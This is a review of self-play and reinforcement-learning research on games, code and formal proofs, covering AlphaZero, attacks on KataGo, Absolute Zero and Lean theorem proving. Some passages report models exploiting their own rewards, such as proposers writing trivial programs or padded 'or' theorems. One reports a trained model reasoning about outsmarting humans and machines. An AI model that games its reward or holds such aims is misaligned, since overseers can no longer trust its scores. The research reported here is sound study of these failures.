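In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharpening could explain the gains from RLVR. Training had raised the pass@1 of a small Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They tried to match that gain by sampling from a sharpened version of the untrained model, with each response's probability raised to the fourth power. On an easier benchmark, sharpening gained about 2 points, but on AIME it was no better overall than always choosing the most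 likely next token. The test isn't conclusive, because the sampler was imperfect and more of its responses ended without an answer.

The untrained model then wrote the solutions, but the trained model's most likely token replaced its own wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the untrained model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. So training had taught the model a few useful decisions, but it had also made the model lose some solutions that the mixture could still reach.

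Gaining a new ability and improving the odds of success are partly the same thing. An untrained game network gives some probability to every legal move, so even a random player could in principle play a perfect game of chess. By that standard, AlphaZero only improved its odds too. Pass@64 and pass@256 measure what a model can solve within 64 or 256 attempts, and those cutoffs are arbitrary. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, that is a new ability for anyone who can't run a million attempts.

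### Gains from random rewards

Even when true quality rises, the judge may not be the cause. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
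| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

With coin-flip rewards, the expected score is 50% whatever the model writes, so the judge's average score couldn't rise even though true quality did. This is the opposite of judge exploitation. But the effect depended heavily on the model, and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

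Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model reasoned in Python code more often as training went on, with the share of answers containing code rising from 65% to over 90%. The model can't run the code, but it was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote some and 28.0% otherwise. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, even a rise to 100% would have added only 11.5 points, so something else must have improved as well.

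It is also unclear why random rewards would encourage the habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits the size of each training update and, they argue, favours behaviour that is already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and compares the effect to making the model more confident in general. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, the model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards clearly beat the others on the 2025 AIME problems, which were newer than the models.

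Memorisation can't fully explain the gains, because Mao and colleagues found them on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training. At a checkpoint from late in pre-training, accuracy started at 2.5%, and correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. At a checkpoint from soon after the developers switched to higher-quality data, accuracy started at 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Half of the eight runs reached at least 59%. The effect was erratic, though, and at some later checkpoints random rewards lowered accuracy on average.

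Another test replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Apparently, a model that is close to having a skill can acquire it by chance, given a hint about the kind of task but no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as an open question, which seems right.

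Experiments on self-play therefore need a control with random rewards and more than one family of models. Correct rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Without the control, researchers would naturally credit the judge with the whole gain.

### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul sets out three conditions for improvement in a closed system. The system's feedback must stay aligned with what an outside observer wants, its experience must cover everything the observer cares about, and it must have enough scale, meaning capacity and computing resources. Schaul describes these conditions as sufficient for mastering any capability in the abstract, but as necessary in a later heading.

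These conditions are sufficient for a single question. By the endpoint formula, enough training leads the policy to the highest-scoring answer it can reach, which under these conditions is the right one. But aligned feedback can be almost as hard to get as the answer. A judge would need the result of the local election to grade claims about it reliably. Feedback is easier to get in Schaul's main example, a closed system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (then unproved), because a proof checker can provide it. Schaul acknowledges that this avoids most of the difficulty.

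Some improvement is possible without fully meeting these conditions. Random rewards can help even though they aren't aligned feedback, and in the earlier three-answer example a flawed judge raised accuracy for two rounds before lowering it. Coverage can also be incomplete, since practice on one question can improve answers to others. But by the same formula, mastering a question requires both aligned feedback and a right answer within the policy's reach. Some minimum scale is also necessary, as the smallest models in Song and colleagues' tests couldn't check their own work well enough to benefit.

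Schaul suggests making the feedback condition easier to meet by training on many narrow language games, each with its own reliable score, instead of looking for one judge that can score everything. Something still has to choose the games, but Schaul argues that this is easier than scoring every answer, because the system can play a game for a while and then assess whether it helped.

### When the data stops holding learnable structure

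Broad coverage doesn't guarantee anything left to learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a loop stalls unless the learnable structure in its data keeps increasing. They use epiplexity to measure that structure for the model in training. Tasks that are too easy are like rule 15 and tasks that are too hard are like rule 30, so the loop has to keep producing tasks with structure the model can learn, like rule 54. They cite earlier systems that failed to do this, including one whose proposer drifted towards programs that return their input unchanged.

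In their own small experiment, a model proposed programming tasks and solved them, with results checked by running the programs. Some tasks required predicting a program's output, some finding an input that would produce a given output, and some writing the program itself. The estimated epiplexity of the tasks varied widely from round to round but did not rise steadily. Meanwhile, the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. In a separate comparison, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable structure, and tasks that required writing the program had the most.

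The "only" in the title is stronger than this evidence supports. The experiment had one loop, in which structure didn't steadily grow and ability declined, and no comparison loop in which structure did grow. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity is a new and little-tested measure, and that more structure doesn't necessarily mean better performance on a task. They propose keeping the proposer and verifier in step with the solver, giving the model more capacity as it improves, and having it seek outside information, which would mean the loop was no longer closed. They haven't tested these together in a working system.

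Their diagnosis does fit AlphaZero, which kept improving under fixed rules. Each gain in skill also gave it a stronger opponent, so its games still contained something it hadn't learned.

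## Board games and other games with exact rules

Self-play has its best record in board games, where the rules determine who won. A program can learn from millions of games without learning a judge's mistakes. It can still end up with serious weaknesses, because the rules score only the games it plays.

### From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

TD-Gammon was a neural network that estimated who would win from any backgammon position. On each turn, the program chose the move that led to the position with the best estimate. Training adjusted the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one, and the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, information about who won spread back from final positions to earlier ones. After about 1.5 million games against itself, one version lost a 40-game match to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The dice probably helped,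 because they lead to a wide range of positions whatever the players intend.

Go and chess have no dice, and looking a move or two ahead isn't enough to play them well. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level within a couple of days and five million games of self-play. After three days it beat the original AlphaGo 100–0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

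AlphaZero is a more general version of the same program. Its network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Search.** From the current position, the program explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high p, that lead to positions with a high v, and that it has explored little so far. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π.
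2. **Play.** The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. **Learn.** Training moves p towards π and v towards z, for every position in the game.
4. **Repeat.** The updated network guides the next search.

Suppose the network gives a promising sacrifice a probability of only 5% and a safe retreat 60%. The search tries the sacrifice a few times, finds that it leads to positions with a high v, and ends up spending 70% of its effort there. Training then moves the network's 5% towards 70%. The next time a similar position arises, the search starts with a good guess and can use its effort to look further ahead, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

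For each position, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves a, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. Of the quantities in this formula, only z comes from the fixed judge. The targets π and the estimates v change throughout training.

The estimate v works much like a learned judge inside the program, and early in training it is badly wrong. The search can even concentrate on v's errors, because it explores a move more when v overrates the positions that follow. But the program then plays that move and loses more often than v predicted, so the next update lowers v for those positions, a correction that a frozen reward model never receives.

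Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to update the network. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo in under two. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. The fully trained programs then played matches of 100 games each:

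| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero and its opponents ran on different hardware in the chess and shogi matches, so the exact margins don't mean much. The amount of search is more informative. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have been much better at choosing which lines to examine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ in chess and 10⁷¹ in shogi, yet AlphaZero's settings were almost the same for both and worked in each.

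With an exact judge, exploitation is harmless: if AlphaZero finds a bizarre way to win at chess, its designers have what they wanted.

The score in self-play can't show whether the program is improving, because one copy's win is the other's loss and the average result is always zero. Progress shows only in games against a different opponent, such as an older version, another program or a person. Designers care about strength against all the opponents the program might meet, but training measures results against only one.

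### Beating KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that trains much like AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

Each attacker started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the weights. It faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, then versions that searched more. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations explored before each move. KataGo is superhuman with about 64 visits or more.

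An attacking program trained with 0.13% as much computation as the Go program KataGo won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. The attacker left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, and then ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them, but the formal rules KataGo trained under count them, so KataGo lost on points. Even in Go, the exact rules can differ slightly from what people mean by winning. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

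The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Attacker's win rate |
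|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, but they leave little doubt that more search alone is not a practical defence.

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but its trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The author won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. A human professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method to beat several other Go programs.

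The rules scored all these games correctly. The likely cause is that ring-shaped groups seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so training rarely corrects v for positions that contain them. The first defence supports this explanation. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The judge and the learning method stayed the same, but by May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits of search.

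The protection didn't last. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was KataGo's own, which by then included more ring positions. Another alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame. New attackers beat all three:

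| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
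| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped against some of these attacks. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The long ring won 4% at 4,096 visits.

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. Similar shapes come up in ordinary games, but the rule almost never matters there, so self-play does little to train KataGo for the exceptions.

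Missing positions explain only part of the problem. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker, but a new variation on the ring still worked. People who have learned to handle one ring find the others no harder, while KataGo seems to learn them almost one at a time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because playing an opponent identical in strength and reasoning encourages little exploration. Their results with a vision transformer make the usual network design a less likely cause, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. Training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect KataGo, but in their experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

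A more recent match shows that KataGo is also some way from perfect in ordinary play. In July 2026 it lost 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, who received a two-stone head start. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the head start was worth about 18.5 points at the start of the deciding game. Shin won that game by 11.5 points, so KataGo made up about seven while limited to 20 seconds a move. The report describes a quiet contest over territory, so Shin doesn't seem to have used the ring attack.

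### Cycles and leagues

The attacks also show a cycle in which amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Such cycles are a problem for self-play because each new version can beat the last one without getting stronger overall.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind give an example in which players are points on a disc. A player on the edge at angle a scores sin(a − b) against one at angle b. The best reply to a player at 0° is at 90°, and successive best replies are at 180°, 270° and 0° again. Each new player beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, but the fourth is identical to the starting player. All of these players average exactly zero against the full set of players on the edge.

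Most games mix cycles with real differences in strength. For any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and in which neither seat has an advantage, the payoff splits into two parts:

payoff(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + c(a, b).

Here r(a), the strength rating of a, is a's average payoff against all players, and c is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for every player. Self-play selects a new player by its total payoff against the old one. Suppose the new player's rating is 0.1 lower, but it has a cyclic advantage of 0.3 over the old player. Its total payoff is then 0.2, so self-play selects it even though it is weaker overall.

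Some researchers have argued that cycles matter less at high levels of play in real games such as Go. Wang and colleagues count their results as evidence against this, because their attacker beats KataGo, which beats the best human professionals. The attacker is not a high-level player itself, but any opponent can use its strategy, so the weakness is still real.

A common remedy is to train against a wider range of opponents while keeping the same judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league, where its main players faced current and past versions of themselves and of other players. They played more often against opponents that beat them. The league also contained exploiters, which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main players. Like the attackers of KataGo, an exploiter didn't need to be good at the game in general. AlphaStar began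 by imitating human games, and in 2019 it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

The same problem can appear in much smaller systems. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained programs to play simulated badminton rallies. When the programs practised mainly against their most recent versions, progress tended to level off after about 3 million training steps, which Ding suggests may reflect overfitting to a narrow style. Ding therefore used many more old opponents in the second half of training. Some versions still did unusually well or badly against particular opponents, as one would expect if cycles remained.

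Leagues take a lot of computation, and they can protect only against weaknesses that some member finds. The nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo applied the same idea on a small scale, and a newly trained attacker could still beat it afterwards. Other methods are designed to approach a Nash equilibrium directly. They have worked in poker and in the board game Stratego, but nobody has shown that they would remove KataGo's weaknesses.

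### Private conventions in games of cooperation

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe even against strangers, but this guarantee doesn't extend to cooperative games. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right both work if everyone does the same. A driver trained among copies of itself might learn either convention, and could then cause accidents in countries that use the other.

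Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. Programs trained by self-play invent conventions, such as a hint about red meaning "play your newest card". These conventions work very well between copies of one program. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hengyuan Hu and colleagues tested a leading self-play method whose programs averaged about 24 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves. When they paired programs from separate training runs, the average fell to about 2.5.

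Every one of those games was scored correctly. The difference came from the partner. Training measured how well a program played with itself, but the designers wanted one that could play with anyone. Hu and colleagues therefore randomly relabelled the game for one partner during training, for example by swapping the colours. A convention that singles out red no longer works under this training, so the program has to rely on conventions that would make sense under any labelling. With human partners, their best program averaged about 16 points, against about 9 for the ordinary self-play program.

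In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe, and they do much better if they can coordinate their moves, even in the "no-press" version, which bans messages. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the full game, it learned a style of play that was incompatible with that of programs trained first on human games.

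In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but added a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human players. Their new program, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and two versions of it averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. The program already had the definition of winning from the rules, and the human data helped it predict which conventions its partners were likely to follow.

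### Training language models on games

An exact judge is of limited use outside a game if the program learns only to win that game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether playing simple games could improve a language model's general reasoning. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker), and a small negotiation game in which players trade resources. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

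They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and other subjects. None of these tasks affected the training reward. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Average before (%) | After imitation (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
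| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The judge only determined who had won a game, so exploiting it can't explain a higher score in mathematics. The higher score is good evidence of a gain beyond what the judge measures, but weaker evidence that the games taught the models to reason, because the models may already have had much of that ability.

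Only the base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and answer in a set format, made large gains. The other two models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The base models also had trouble with more than strategy, since Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%. Self-play on all three games raised its average win rate over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but the ordinary instruction-tuned model already won 57.6%. So part of the improvement was probably in following the rules and completing answers properly, which would also help on the benchmarks.

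Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Against an opponent that moved at random, training collapsed. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark gains were smaller than with self-play and levelled off. They conclude that the model had learned to exploit one opponent's habits. The rising win rate alone doesn't show this, since real learning would also raise it, but the weaker benchmark results suggest that a changing opponent helps.

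They argue that these controls also rule out the effect of random rewards, which can raise the scores of some Qwen models. That goes a little too far, because the result of a game against a random player still depends on how well the model plays. A better control would pick the winner by coin flip after each game. The 8-point gain for OctoThinker, a Llama-family model, is more reassuring, since random rewards did little for Llama models in the earlier experiments.

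To see what carried over from the games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values, which is essential in poker, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This fits the idea that general habits transfer better than specialised ones, although it doesn't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

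Transfer within games is easier to interpret. On larger versions of the three games, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, the self-play model won 36.1% of games on average, compared with 18.4% after imitation and 11.0% before training. Related work suggests that the transfer to reasoning isn't limited to these three games. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on self-play in the word game Adversarial Taboo, and a study in which a model that practised only visual games improved at mathematics.

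Liu and colleagues' results also show that training with an exact judge can damage abilities that the judge doesn't measure. Some roles have an advantage, such as the first player in tic-tac-toe, so they subtracted each role's average result from its reward. If the first player averages +0.3, a win in that role counts as 0.7 and a draw as −0.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

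## Self-invented tasks checked by a program

Few useful skills can be practiced against an opponent under a rule that decides who won. In programming and formal mathematics, a model can instead invent its own problems and have a program check the solutions. The checker stays fixed, but what the solver learns also depends on which problems the proposer writes.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model to play both roles. Every task involves a Python program, an input and the output that the program produces. There are three types:

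- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output. Any input that works counts.
- **Induction:** write the program, given a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python then tests it on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

The proposer's prompt contains a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. For the first two task types, the proposer writes a program and an input. Python runs the program twice, and the task is valid only if the program finishes without an error, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output both times. That output becomes the answer key, so the proposer doesn't need to supply the answer.

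The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a formatting error. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that the solver gets right, except that it is zero when s is 0. If the solver makes eight attempts, a task that it solves once earns the proposer 0.875, a task that it solves four times earns 0.5, and a task that it always or never solves earns nothing. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

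Only the solver's judge is strictly fixed. The proposer's reward for a given task falls as the solver improves, which pushes the proposer towards new tasks.

Training began with a single example program, which returned its input unchanged. The models themselves had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues tested them on three programming benchmarks and six in mathematics:

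| Starting model | Code before (%) | Code after (%) | Mathematics before (%) | Mathematics after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

Mathematics scores improved most in nearly every case, although the models practiced only on code. As with the games in SPIRAL, exploiting the judge can't explain this improvement, because Python never scored an answer to a mathematics problem.

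The 7B coder model averaged 50.4% across the two subjects, 1.8 points more than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. But the latter had started from the general Qwen2.5 model. Starting from that same model, Zhao and colleagues reached 46.8% with invented tasks, only 1.8 points below the 48.6% reached with 57,000 human-written ones. That is impressive for a method that uses no human-written problems.

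Some of the gain may also have little to do with the tasks. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 already scored 37.0% in mathematics, so self-play may partly have brought out ability the model already had. Random rewards can do the same for some Qwen models, and the ablations don't include a run with random rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama models, and the Llama model trained with self-play gained about 3 points in each subject.

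Training the proposer mattered surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for tasks, the overall average fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 3.0 points when they left earlier tasks out of the prompt, and by 3.5 when they used only deduction tasks.

The researchers also report several failures. When they required new programs to build on old ones, the proposer often wrote a program that called an old one and returned its result unchanged. Extra rewards for complex or varied programs didn't help. Some programs contained variables that gave away the answer, yet removing those variables lowered performance. The trained Llama model sometimes produced alarming reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Python checked only final answers, so the reward didn't discourage such reasoning.

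### Questions without a single answer

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues found that a loop of this kind collapsed without the seemingly minor precaution of running every program twice.

A Python program that prints an unordered set of three words may print them in a different order each time it runs. If all six orders are equally likely, a solver that understands the program perfectly will still match the recorded output only one time in six. The judge correctly compares the answer with that output, but the question has no single right answer, so the solver learns nothing from the score. Meanwhile, the proposer earns 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, as much as it would for a hard problem worth learning. Training therefore makes such programs more common, and checking answers exactly doesn't prevent this.

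Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs it wrote itself, and they varied the filter, the solver's reward and the proposer's reward. The filter admitted either only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or anything it could parse. The solver's reward came either from the true output or from agreement, the share of its 16 answers that matched the answer being scored. The agreement reward resembles a majority vote and uses no correct answers. The proposer's reward rose with the solver's error rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

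They ran seven combinations in Python and again in a toy language with 15 operators, where every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer.

| Filter | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
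| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, training succeeded with the filter and collapsed without it, regardless of the reward. With the filter, a solver that never saw a correct answer during training performed almost as well as one that had.

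The toy language separates two causes of collapse, wrong shared answers and ambiguous questions. Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed there too, because it could settle on wrong shared answers. A solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy, because the toy language can't produce an ambiguous question. Pu and colleagues therefore call the filter redundant in that case. That seems slightly too strong, because those two runs didn't clearly learn anything either. With 150 test problems per run, each toy-language figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the smaller differences mean little.

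Ambiguous questions explain why a solver with the right answers stops learning in Python. They are a weaker explanation for the drop in its accuracy from 14% to almost zero, because an uninformative score should have left accuracy roughly unchanged.

With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, Python training surprisingly collapsed faster when the proposer used true outputs than when it used its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They suggest that a proposer with access to the true outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers agree more easily, so the solver reaches a false consensus sooner. This is plausible, but the filter also produces cleaner programs, and it prevents collapse. In the toy language, final accuracy was higher with the grounded proposer (0.38 against 0.18), so the faster collapse is a finding about the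 Python runs, and its cause is still uncertain.

Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the rejected programs through the filter in the version of the loop with claimed outputs and agreement. Admitting 5% lowered accuracy on new programs only from 0.674 to 0.668, but it widened the gap between agreement and correctness on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was 0.651 with 20% admitted and fell to 0.004 with 40%. At 40%, a broader average that included other kinds of programming task was still at its starting level, so a team watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

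Even with the strict filter, progress stopped at around step 440. New problems drove rapid progress for about 160 steps, but this slowed as the solver relied on old ones. By late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the pool.

### Conjectures and proofs

Formal mathematics avoids ambiguous output. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or model writes both the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small program checks every step. A proof either passes or fails, and the result doesn't change from one run to the next.

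The difficulty is finding enough theorems that the model can sometimes prove. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) therefore had a model invent theorems as well as prove them. They trained the proposer on those of its earlier conjectures that the solver could only just prove, so the conjectures got harder as the solver improved. After generating 51.3 billion tokens in training, the system had proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection. The previous best was 13.1%, from a method that trained on its own correct proofs without inventing theorems. With 3,200 attempts at each, the final model proved only 8 of 644 hard problems based on the Putnam, an American university competition. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the method's conjectures drift towards a few topics and that its training can be unstable.

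Google DeepMind's AlphaProof relies much less on invented problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that every game of chess starts from the same position, but mathematics has no such starting point. They therefore used a language model to translate about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof learned much as AlphaZero did, with a network that suggests proof steps, a search that explores them and Lean to check the result. It tried either to prove or to disprove each statement, choosing at random. A bad translation could therefore still provide practice, because AlphaProof could try to disprove a false statement.

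AlphaProof uses invented tasks only when it can't solve a problem by searching. A language model then writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general ones, and AlphaProof trains on them until it solves the original or gives up. On two sets of competition problems, this method solved 15 percentage points more of the problems than a search that took 12 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, but it used far more computation, up to hundreds of chip-days per problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition.

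In longer runs, self-play can go wrong even when Lean checks every proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model try to prove 3,323 theorems. For each theorem it hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote an easier, related one for practice. When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, over 80% of its theorems eventually ended in strings of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving "A or B" requires proving only one of them, so extra clauses can make a statement harder to work through without adding any mathematics. The solver got more problems it could prove, and all its proofs were valid, but it proved fewer of the target theorems.

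Lean was never the weak point. The proposer exploited its own reward, which measured difficulty when the designers wanted useful practice. Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a frozen language model that scores each invented theorem on how relevant and how simple it is. With the guide, the theorems kept their normal form. The researchers fitted curves to estimate what share of the targets each version would eventually solve:

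- With the guide, the estimate was 67.1%, and without it 65.5%. The fits vary by about 1.1 points, so the guide's benefit is real at most on a modest scale.
- When the proposer had no target theorem to work towards, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.
- A frozen proposer beat ordinary reinforcement learning but fell behind both versions with a trained one, because the solver soon mastered everything it wrote.

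The last result suggests that training the proposer matters more in a long run than the 1.4 points in *Absolute Zero* would imply.

Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the theorems. Self-play solved almost 10% of these, which looks like a new ability. Self-play had twice as many attempts, though, and a second ordinary run would probably have solved a few of these theorems too. The 7-billion-parameter model also outperformed a 671-billion-parameter one, but it had used about 1,900 attempts per theorem, including practice, while the larger model had four.

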